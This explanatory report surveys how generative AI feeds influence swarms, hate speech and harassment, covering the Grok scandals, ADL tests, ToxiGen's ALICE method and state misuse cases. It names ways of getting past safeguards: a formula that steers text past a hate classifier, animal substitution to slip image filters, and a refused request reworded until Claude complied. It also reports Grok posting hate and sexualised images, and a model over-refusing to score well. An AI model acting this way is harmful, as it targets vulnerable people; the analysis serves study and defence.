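Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argued in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that the attention problem may not last. An *AI swarm* is a group of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past interactions and work together towards one goal. Each agent can write in its own style and join conversations at different times, so the accounts look unrelated.

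A swarm could ease the attention problem because it doesn't have to attract readers to a new website. Its agents could join a forum for parents or football fans, talk about ordinary things for months and bring up politics only once other members know them. They could also fake a consensus. People often judge what is normal or acceptable by what those around them seem to think, so 20 friendly members who appear to agree might influence someone who wouldn't be swayed by a single stranger's argument. And the agents could react to one another's posts so that a platform's ranking system treats a message as popular and shows it to more people.

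In 2023, Simon and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people and later feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". It is now technically possible, and operators already use agents with long-term memory. Swarms of these agents would still need accounts that platforms don't delete, and investigators can look for signs of coordination in the timing and targets of posts, even if every post is different.

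Several members of the *Science* team also worked on the simulation by Olejnik and colleagues. In it, a manager agent directs a group of operator accounts on an artificial social network, and the researchers compare the simulated civilians' opinions with those in a matching run without operators. The civilians' opinions moved in the campaign's direction. But the researchers set the rules for how an exposure changes an opinion before starting each run, so the simulation can't measure how far real people would move, and Olejnik and colleagues don't claim that it can.

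Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, studied Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where AI agents, registered and instructed by people, write all the posts. They analysed 673,127 posts by about 94,000 agents and classified 1% as political propaganda. Ten agents wrote 24% of the propaganda posts.

The propaganda on Moltbook didn't spread much. Only 6.6% of the comments under it were political propaganda, and most were neither political nor propaganda. Of all posts on the site, 69% received no comments. Only a minority of the agents that posted propaganda repeatedly used nearly identical messages. Moltbook shows that large numbers of agents don't automatically amplify propaganda, but it is a weak test of the swarm argument, which concerns agents that someone has coordinated to influence people. Some of the accounts may also have been people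 pretending to be agents.

The Malaysian platform was closer to a swarm that targets people, because one system managed all its fake accounts, but it apparently reached few real users.

The Zurich team's experiment on Reddit is the best evidence that AI accounts can enter a human community without arousing suspicion. However, members of that forum post their opinions to get replies, so the accounts were sure of an attentive reader. The accounts also argued with one person at a time and did not try to fake a consensus. No published field study has tested whether a coordinated group of such accounts could change what a whole community believes.

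## Do generative models increase hate speech?

Generative models have added a lot of hateful imagery to social media, and some of it has reached millions of viewers. Nobody has measured whether the total amount of hate speech has risen as a result, or whether people who watch the videos become more prejudiced.

A model can contribute in three ways:

- *Unprompted hate.* The model attacks a group although its user asked for nothing of the kind.
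- *Hate on request.* A user asks for hateful material, openly or in code, and the model supplies it.
- *Disguised hate.* A user makes a joke, a cartoon or a fake news report that carries the message by implication. It may contain no word or symbol that a filter would recognise.

### From Tay to Grok

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after Twitter users baited it. Tay repeated abuse in some posts because users asked it to, and imitated abuse in others without being prompted.

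Nine years later, Grok, a far more capable chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in a similar way. Grok answers people publicly on X, so its replies already have an audience. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI began deleting the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

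xAI's fuller explanation, which The Post Millennial quotes, blamed an update made late on 7 July that had brought old instructions back into use. These made Grok too ready to echo other users' posts, including extremist ones. The company said the update had been live for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying language model.

Another possible cause is an instruction xAI had added a few days earlier, that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The Decoder called xAI's account a flimsy excuse and pointed to Musk's open wish for a political counterweight to ChatGPT. Both causes could have contributed, since a chatbot told to be provocative may also echo provocative users more readily. Outsiders can't determine the cause, because xAI publishes Grok's instructions but very little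 about its training. If xAI's account is right, a change of instructions was enough to make a widely used chatbot post hate speech within hours, without retraining.

Failures like this are conspicuous and companies correct them quickly. They probably account for very little of the hate speech online.

### What models will produce on request

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) found that GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text. They thought OpenAI's precautions were strong and worried more about copies that nobody controlled. GPT-4chan, which a researcher fine-tuned in 2022 on 4chan posts, was roughly that kind of copy. It imitated a message board where abuse was already normal, so it is better evidence of how easily one person can automate hate speech than of how its posts affected anyone.

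The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four video generators between August and October 2025. The ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports how each responded to the same 50 prompts, all of which used terms or references common among extremists. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30, Google's Veo 3 ten, Hedra's Character-3 two and the older Sora 1 none. Sora 2 did better partly because, after testing Sora 1, the ADL had shown OpenAI several of the prompts that Sora 2 later refused. OpenAI discontinued Sora in March 2026.

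Open-weight language models also comply with some requests for hateful content. For *The Safety Divide*, the ADL sent ten prompts to 17 such models, ten times each. By the ADL's count, 14% of the responses to a request for Holocaust denial were harmful, and no model tried to refuse a prompt built on an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. But the scoring relied on keywords, and those for hate speech included "racist" and "sexist", which a model might well use to object to the request. The ADL added some human review and concedes that it may have misclassified responses.

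Refusals also raised a model's score. One OpenAI model got 0.99 out of 1 by refusing almost everything. GPT-5 scored 0.75, below the older GPT-4o's 0.94, and the ADL thought this might be partly because GPT-5 more often answered the question and discussed the stereotype. Such an answer could be more useful than a refusal to someone who half believes the stereotype.

In all of these tests, the testers write the hateful requests, so the results show what a determined user can get from a model but not how many users try.

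### Hate without slurs

*ToxiGen* is a collection of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half intended to be hateful and half harmless. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write them by showing it similar examples. About 98% contain no slurs or swearing. The researchers wanted such material because *classifiers*, the programs that sort posts into hateful and harmless, were bad at recognising implicit hate and tended to flag harmless sentences that merely mentioned a minority.

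In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were in toxic posts. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating a group's name as a sign of hate. This leads it both to flag sentences that condemn racism and to miss insults phrased as compliments.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also built a method called ALICE that writes sentences to fool a particular classifier. It changes how GPT-3 picks each word. For a hateful sentence, every candidate word gets the score

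½ log(probability that GPT-3 would write it) + ½ log(probability that the classifier would call the sentence harmless)

ALICE's first term keeps the sentence fluent, and its second steers the sentence past the classifier. In a small test, 26.4% of the sentences written with ALICE fooled HateBERT, a classifier trained on abusive posts, compared with 16.8% of those written without it. But people also judged fewer of the ALICE sentences to be hateful. The method evaded the classifier partly by toning down the message, which makes it less useful to anyone trying to spread hate.

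Further training on the same statements made the classifier HateBERT better at recognising hate written by people. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on one collection and from 0.47 to 0.66 on another.

Image models have the same weakness. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) took 65 hateful scenes from 4chan and Wikimedia Commons and asked image models to recreate them with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or a popular toy character instead of people. Of 14,250 requests, 88.3% produced an image that human annotators judged hateful. The most cautious model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, produced one for 67% to 75% of requests, depending on the task. It drew 77% of the scenes described in Chinese but 56% of those described in English.

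Chu and colleagues then ran five detectors on 4,370 of the hateful images. GPT-5.5 caught 73.9% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 42.5%, and LlavaGuard, a model made for safety checks, caught 28.0%. Two commercial moderation services also missed all 30 of the Wikimedia originals, which showed people, so the animals weren't the only problem. A simple remedy, using software to turn the animals back into people before classifying the image, worked well.

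The annotators had seen the human versions of the scenes before judging the animal ones. A viewer who saw only the animal cartoon might not notice the insult, so the 88.3% may be somewhat high.

### How much is on the platforms?

Google released Veo 3 in May 2025. By 1 July Media Matters, a left-leaning American watchdog, had found racist videos on TikTok that were apparently made with it, using clips of at most eight seconds. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* reported 14.2 million views for the most popular, a joke about police shooting Black people. That October, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) described British videos of violence against migrants and other racist clips, which together had almost 8.5 million views. Most covert influence operations have reached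 far smaller audiences.

*AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, covers 307 posts made between January 2025 and February 2026, with 30.3 million views in total. Of these posts, 98.4% date from June 2025 or later. Israel and Iran were at war that June, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new video tools from the effect of news about the war. One Instagram account made 5.5% of the posts and drew 18.6% of the views.

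In India the increase came earlier and consisted largely of images. *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) analyses 1,326 anti-Muslim posts from 297 accounts and finds few before mid-2024 and a sharp rise afterwards. Sexualised images of Muslim women drew the most engagement.

The researchers chose those accounts because the accounts regularly posted hate, and CyberWell was looking for antisemitism. Collections made this way show that people view AI-generated hate speech, but they can't show what share of all hate speech it makes up. No published study seems to have measured that share, and the closest figures are for other kinds of posts.

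| Kind of post | Share made with AI |
|---|---|
| Misleading social media posts in more than 50 languages | 7.3% |
| Images in posts on X about the 2024 US election | 12.3% |
| Texts in posts on X about the same election | About 1% |
| Short posts of any kind on X, April to June 2026 | 9% |
| Short posts of any kind on Reddit, April to June 2026 | 3% |

The first figure comes from *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) and the election figures from *Synthetic Politics* (2025). The 2026 figures are from the detection company Pangram, as reported by The Decoder. Together, the figures suggest that people still write most hateful text, and that the AI-generated share is probably higher among images. This is a rough guess, because election posts are a poor proxy for hate speech and the older figures predate the current video tools.

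Hate speech can also increase without generative models. *A Platform Problem* (Cohen, 2025) describes a study that found hate speech rose on X between January 2022 and June 2023, before convincing AI video was widely available. Changes in moderation matter too. *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers an investigation by the Nexus Project, a research group on antisemitism. The group found that much of the antisemitic content on Instagram was AI-generated, but attributed the surge to Meta's decision to moderate less from January 2025.

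A better measurement is feasible. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *HATEDAY*, a hate speech dataset that represents a whole day on Twitter. Similar samples from several years, sorted into human-made and machine-made posts, would come close to showing whether generative models increase hate speech.

### Who profits from it

Some of the people who make this material seem to do it just for profit. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank in London, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism traced more than 100 Facebook pages and groups to a business in Sri Lanka. The pages and groups had 1.6 million followers and posted anti-migrant content about Britain, often AI-generated (ISD, 2025). International Business Times UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate* puts the operator's earnings at $300,000. The BBC found dozens of connected accounts doing similar work, some of them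 run from Vietnam and the Maldives.

One creator of anti-Muslim Facebook posts told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that AI had made everything on his page, including its name. He also said he copied protest videos from TikTok and Twitter. Both methods gave him free material, so the business could probably survive without a generative model, though with less variety. Meta removed the accounts.

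Platforms pay for attention in several ways. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 11 TikTok accounts that posted racist AI videos and also listed products for sale, typically for a commission of up to 20%. Only three had made any sales. Landymore (2026) reports in *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* that Meta has paid prominent neo-Nazi accounts directly through an invitation-only programme. A creator who is paid by the view doesn't need to believe the message or persuade anyone of it. If a video costs almost nothing to make, it is worth posting dozens in the hope that one draws a large audience.

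### Does more supply mean more harm?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that extra false content mostly goes unread because people don't want more of it. That argument is weaker for hateful videos, because they are short, many viewers find them funny, and recommendation systems deliver them to people who never searched for them. Harrison Dupré writes that when the Nexus Project watched antisemitic videos on a new Instagram account, nearly the whole feed became antisemitic in less than an hour.

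A high view count for a racist AI video doesn't show that people saw more hate than they otherwise would have. Without that video, the same viewers might have watched a racist one made by a person.

Some evidence links frequent exposure to hate speech with lower sensitivity to it and greater prejudice. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Soral and colleagues, which found this link in surveys and a small experiment in Poland. The surveys can't rule out that prejudiced people see more hate speech to begin with. The study also predates generative models, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with AI-generated videos.

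Knowing that AI made hateful content may not protect people much from its effects. Raters in the *ToxiGen* study found statements about equally harmful whether they imagined a human or an AI as the author. In late 2025, fake videos showed Black women boasting of abusing food benefits. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) reports that one user admitted a video was fake but urged others to share it anyway because it matched their view of benefit fraud. Media Matters notes that racist cartoons spread stereotypes for generations without looking real. An "AI-generated" label corrects the mistaken belief that a video is real, but the stereotype doesn't depend on that belief.

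Hate speech can also hurt members of the group it attacks, who see it themselves, even if it changes nobody's mind. There is less evidence on whether AI-generated hate speech leads to violence. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate notes that people used AI images to stoke unrest in Britain after the Southport killings of 2024, but nobody knows how much the images contributed to the unrest beyond the effect of the false rumours about the attacker. The studies linking social media to hate crime mostly concern posts by people.

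### Detection, definitions and lawful speech

Platforms remove much of this material, but unevenly. By the time of CyberWell's report, TikTok had removed 88% of the posts in its collection, Meta 67%, YouTube 28% and X 20%. Platforms removed 87% of the posts that called for or glorified violence against Jews, the highest rate for any type of post, but often after they had been widely viewed. Most of the posts that stayed up were implicit, such as jokes, stereotypes and videos labelled as satire. CyberWell also reports posts to several of these platforms as a trusted partner, so hateful posts that nobody reports may stay up more often. In India, users or researchers reported 187 of the 1,326 posts, and only one had been removed when the report appeared.

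TikTok's own figure is much higher. The company says it removed 96.3% of hate speech and related content in the last quarter of 2025 before any user reported it, according to *The Escalating Challenge of Online Hate Speech*. This figure excludes any hate speech that TikTok did not find.

Language models now do much of the work of detecting hate speech, but their results are inconsistent. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the Annenberg School for Communication compared several AI moderation systems on identical content and found that some systems accepted posts that others flagged as hateful. Detection is also difficult because platform rules often depend on what the author meant. For example, a racist and a journalist reporting on racism may post the same picture. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* points out that detectors seldom try to capture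 this intent.

Even an accurate detector can remove a lot of harmless speech, because most posts aren't hateful. Suppose 1% of a million posts are hateful, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 hateful posts and 19,800 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged posts would be harmless. This problem is hard to see in laboratory tests where about half the images are hateful, as in *AnimalFarm*.

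CyberWell uses the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which critics say can treat criticism of Israel as hatred of Jews. This dispute has a limited effect on CyberWell's totals because 75.6% of the posts matched the definition's example covering stereotypes and conspiracy theories about Jews as such.

The ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) ranks chatbots using more than 25,000 chats, with overall scores from 80 for Claude to 21 for Grok, according to Particle's *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism*. The overall scores combine responses to anti-Jewish, extremist and "anti-Zionist" material, as Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* (2026) notes. Someone who regards anti-Zionism as a political position would want that part scored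 separately.

Meta defended its cut in moderation by saying it had been censoring harmless content. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, has since ruled in at least one case that the company left up hate speech. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* found that an AI video faking a British local politician's views on immigration was hate speech against refugees and that Meta had to remove it.

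*Counter-speech* answers hate instead of removing it, which avoids the risk of censorship. *Tending to the Digital Commons* (Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch, 2025) examines using language models to write it. Most people who see hate speech online don't respond, and a model could make responding easier by drafting a reply for them. The experiments in which chatbots weakened belief in conspiracy theories give some reason for hope, but their participants had agreed to a conversation. A reply might reach other readers even if the person who posted the hate ignores it. It would do little to discourage someone who posts hate for money, since most platforms count an angry reply as engagement.

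## What does automation change about harassing a person?

Automation makes it easy to send one person more abuse than they can read, and it lets people with no technical skill make sexual deepfakes of someone else. Harassment works if the target becomes frightened or exhausted, or stops speaking in public, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone or reach a wide audience.

Most influence operations fail because hardly anyone sees their posts. A harasser rarely has this problem, because the target usually has a public account and reads what arrives there. A journalist can't ignore messages from strangers, since some are tips and some may be serious threats. Some kinds of harassment depend on other people, since a smear has to reach the target's friends or colleagues and a false complaint has to convince a platform's moderators. But these audiences are small and the harasser knows where to find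 them, so the objection that nobody pays attention to AI propaganda is weak when applied to harassment.

### What it costs the sender and the target

Suppose someone sends a journalist 10,000 hostile messages, and each takes five seconds to read:

10,000 × 5 seconds = 50,000 seconds, or almost 14 hours

By Musser's averages, paying people to write that many short posts would cost about $4,400, while using a model without checking its output would cost about $100. At 2025 prices, the model would probably cost less than $10. The sender also needs accounts that the platform doesn't delete, which can cost more than the text.

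Pasting the same insult 10,000 times takes even less effort than generating 10,000 different ones, but a filter can easily remove identical messages. If every message is different, somebody has to read each one to find the few that mention the journalist's home address or children.

Better filters help only partly. A filter that caught 90% of the messages would still leave 1,000, which would take 83 minutes to read, and it would probably hide some genuine messages too. A friend or a language model could read the messages for the journalist. The journalist could also close the account, which would end the abuse there but give the harasser what they wanted.

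### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account of state harassment involving a generative model. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who used it to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a programme to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

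Most of what is known about the programme's size comes from these status reports. They described 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams in other provinces. The teams used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on more than 300 foreign platforms as well as Chinese ones. The user referred to over 100 tactics, including trolling dissidents' posts, damaging their mental health and pressuring their families.

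One tactic was to announce that a dissident had died. According to the user, operators made a fake obituary for Jie Lijian and photos of a gravestone, then posted them in bulk. The Chinese service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in October 2023 that such material had spread that August. OpenAI also found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary on 24 August 2023, but could not tie the account to a specific operation.

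Other operators tried to get dissidents removed from social media. The user claimed that they had filed thousands of false reports against Hui Bo, a dissident with about 11,000 followers on X, and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. X was restricting his account in November 2025, and a search for his name brought up the lookalike accounts instead. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports or that the reports had caused the restriction.

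Some of the most alarming claims concern actions that left no public trace. The user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that his or her public statements were illegal. A Chinese official reportedly said that others had forged US county court documents to get a platform to remove something, but had not completed the attempt. The user also described plain-clothes officers in China putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, a threat made more frightening by the officers' power to arrest people.

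ChatGPT's known role was mostly clerical. In October 2025 it refused the user's request to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The refusal did not stop the operation, because about two weeks later the user had ChatGPT polish a report on a campaign that closely followed the same plan. The posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. The user suggested that some false reports to platforms included AI-generated screenshots as evidence, but OpenAI could not confirm which other models the teams had used. The case is therefore much better evidence of what a state will do to silence critics than of how much generative models contribute, and a programme with hundreds of staff could have carried out most of the operation without them.

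The same programme was bad at attracting an audience. One status report counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received more than 300 shares or comments. The videos against Takaichi that OpenAI found had at most four views each. Yet the user reported that harassed dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. These claims are unverified, and the user was writing for superiors who would want to hear of successes. The accounts of Hui Bo, the well-known dissident Li Ying ("Teacher Li") and one other target were still active at the end of November 2025, and OpenAI doesn't name anyone who gave up.

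### Finding targets and impersonating them

Before a state can harass its critics, it has to find and learn about them, and generative models now do some of that work. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs unit whose work once required many teams of analysts. By 2026, a single office was using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Two Iranian units used Claude to help build surveillance systems, and one of them analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

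In another case, Claude refused to write a weekly report to help Chinese police counter unrest. The user, whom Anthropic describes as a police academic, then reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". This could include coercive questioning and monitoring their movements. Anthropic also found an operator planning to target Uyghur diaspora journalists with mass complaints and fake accounts, but does not report whether the attack took place. Surveillance differs from harassment, but a shortage of analysts used to limit how many people a state could single out.

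Opposition groups do this too. The network that Anthropic linked to the MEK, the exiled Iranian group, impersonated a real activist on Telegram. Its operators had Claude study roughly 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. At five seconds a post, a person would have needed almost 12 hours just to read them. The operators then had Claude hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that the account was AI-assisted.

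The operators also analysed 51,944 messages from such conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They wanted to recruit and influence these people, not frighten them, and Anthropic does not report what happened to the activist or his contacts. But such impersonation can do harm even if it changes nobody's political views. People in Iran could be in danger if the authorities obtained what they had said to someone they trusted, and the activist's friends now have reason to doubt his real messages.

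### Sexualised fakes and the Grok scandal

A sexualised fake shows a real person undressed or in a sexual scene that never happened. Software for making such images existed well before 2025, but in the last days of that year it became part of X, a large social network. Users began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in ordinary photos, and Grok posted the results publicly.

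*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Three groups estimated what share of its images were sexualised.

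| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000, sorted by two AI models with some manual checks | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | About 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |

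The estimates are closer than they look. The figures in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) imply that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, nearly the same as the *Times* figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, counted more because it included men and children and treated any swimwear or underwear as sexualised.

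None of these figures is a count of victims, because one woman may appear in many images, and some images may show people who agreed to them or who don't exist. The estimate that 23,000 images sexualised children is also imprecise, because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, though even 19,000 in 11 days is extremely high.

For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Visitors had to go looking for those videos, whereas on X the person who asked for the image, the woman in it and the people who knew her could all be on the same platform. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January, when the image was already public.

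X also stood to gain from the traffic. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that four days that month had brought the company's highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

#### How regulators responded

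On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it stopped the account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photos. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

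Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations within weeks. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation on 12 January, two days before X tightened its rules, so the threat of enforcement may have had some effect. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October the regulator had still made no finding, though it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

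The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle, who studied X's obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act, argues that the company should already have assessed Grok's risks. None of its three annual risk reports mentions the chatbot, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. An EU ban on tools for undressing people in photos took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the old ones.

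Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November, alleging that weak safeguards had allowed the images. Women whom users had depicted in sexual fakes brought a separate suit in California. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused to pause that suit or move it to Texas. The cases about these images, which users made in days, have run for most of a year without a final decision.

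### Who falls silent

The best recent figures on silencing come from *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a UN Women survey of 641 women in 119 countries, most of them journalists, activists or writers. Of the journalists, 45% censored themselves on social media because of online abuse, and 22% did so at work. In a similar survey in 2020, 30% had censored themselves on social media. Among all the women, 24% had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to the abuse, and 13% for post-traumatic stress disorder.

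One journalist told the researchers that she resigned in December 2023 because she could not cope with the pressure, and that she was living on rice porridge. An environmental journalist in India said that thousands of forwarded WhatsApp messages called her a traitor, and that local activists then confronted her relatives. She and her colleagues had begun to withdraw from investigative reporting. Neither woman said AI had played a part.

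The abuse can wear people down even if they don't believe it. In UN Women's *The goal is silence* (2026), a journalist says that trolling makes you "start to question your own sense of integrity".

A quarter of the women had gone to the police. Of those, only 10% said that it had led to charges, and 24% said that officers had made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or taking a less visible job. Such steps would silence the women as effectively as the abuse.

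These figures don't measure how common silencing is among women in public life generally. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked people to pass the survey on, and women who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to answer. The rise from 30% to 45% is too large to be chance, but part of it could be because the 2020 and 2025 surveys reached different groups of journalists. The survey also did not cover politicians as a group, so it doesn't measure how many women leave elected office, or decide not to run, because of abuse.

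### How much harassment is automated?

Nobody has measured what share of harassment is now automated. In the UN Women survey, about one in four women reported abuse that involved AI, but only 6% reported deepfakes or other manipulated images. The other cases presumably included text, and a person who receives a threat usually can't tell whether a model wrote it. The survey also closed in November 2025, before the Grok scandal.

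Much of the abuse arrives in private messages that researchers never see, and AI companies publish only selected cases of misuse. Platforms could get better evidence by taking a random sample of the messages that users report as abuse each year and estimating how many came from automated accounts. They wouldn't have to work out who or what wrote every sentence.

A count of abusive messages would not measure how the abuse feels to the target. A target might be less afraid of 10,000 threats after learning that one person had sent them all with a program, or more afraid because that person had put in the effort. No study in this area seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

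## What harms did social media bring, and how strong is the evidence?

The evidence is fairly strong that social media can increase hate crime where hostility to a minority is already common. The evidence is moderate for a small average harm to young people's mental health, and mixed on whether ranked feeds make people dislike their political opponents more. Facebook had warnings about several of these harms and was slow to act.

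### How the business works

Most social networks are free and make money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Anyone can post without an editor's approval, and anyone else can share the post with a tap. There are far more posts than a person could read, so a ranking algorithm predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each one and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

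Documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021 included the points system behind a change to Facebook's ranking in 2018. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. Suppose a holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from a user and a 1% chance of getting a comment, while an insult aimed at a politician has a 5% chance of each:

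Photo: 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5 points

Insult: 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.55 points

The insult scores three times as high, although only a quarter as many people would like it. A furious comment earns as many points as a friendly one. Politicians and publishers who notice this have a reason to post more insults.

### Myanmar

Starting in August 2017, Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook had grown from 1.2 million users in Myanmar in 2014 to 15 million in 2017, and most of them used no other part of the internet.

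The best-known and least cautious verdict on Facebook's role in Myanmar came from Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN's inquiry. In March 2018 he told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar's report, published later that year, called the role "significant". It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and the company's response as slow and ineffective, but said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence still needed to be examined.

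The mission blamed the army above all. The state had been excluding the Rohingya from the nation since the 1960s, and the authorities had encouraged hate speech offline as well as online. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines the military's role in spreading hate speech through 43 Facebook pages in the second half of 2017. Facebook did not remove those pages until August 2018, a year after the expulsions began.

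Facebook paid the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its conduct in Myanmar, and BSR kept control of the text. BSR interviewed 60 people in Myanmar as well as Facebook employees. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) acknowledged for Facebook that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objects that news outlets treated this statement as a confession, when BSR's report was much blander.

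There is good evidence that Facebook carried incitement to a huge audience during the atrocities against the Rohingya, but very little evidence about how many people would have escaped attack if it hadn't. Myanmar's army had its own chain of command and decades of hostility to the Rohingya, so it could probably have expelled them without social media, though perhaps with less public support.

### Hate crime in Germany and Russia

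Economists have come closer to measuring an effect on violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2020) studied attacks on refugees in Germany and tracked anti-refugee posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. When such posts were more common, attacks increased more in towns with many Facebook users than in otherwise similar towns with few.

That pattern alone doesn't show that Facebook contributed to the attacks, because towns with many Facebook users might react more strongly to the news for some other reason. So Müller and Schwarz looked at internet and Facebook outages, which stop residents from seeing posts without changing what they think of refugees. During outages, the link between anti-refugee posts and attacks largely disappeared. Facebook therefore probably contributed to the attacks, but outages also stop people from using the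 platform to organise, and the researchers could not see what any attacker had read.

*Social Media and Xenophobia*, by Petrova, Bursztyn and colleagues, uses the uneven early spread of VK, Russia's largest social network, to estimate its effect on ethnic hate crime. VK caught on early in the home cities of people who had studied at the same university as its founder, for reasons that had little to do with local attitudes to minorities. Where VK spread further, ethnic hate crime rose, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped people find accomplices. The researchers also found some evidence that VK changed attitudes.

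If posts contribute to violence, removing them should reduce it. Germany's NetzDG law, which requires large platforms to remove hateful posts within 24 hours, provides a test. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) found that after the law, far-right users' tweets about refugees became 4% less toxic and anti-refugee crimes fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

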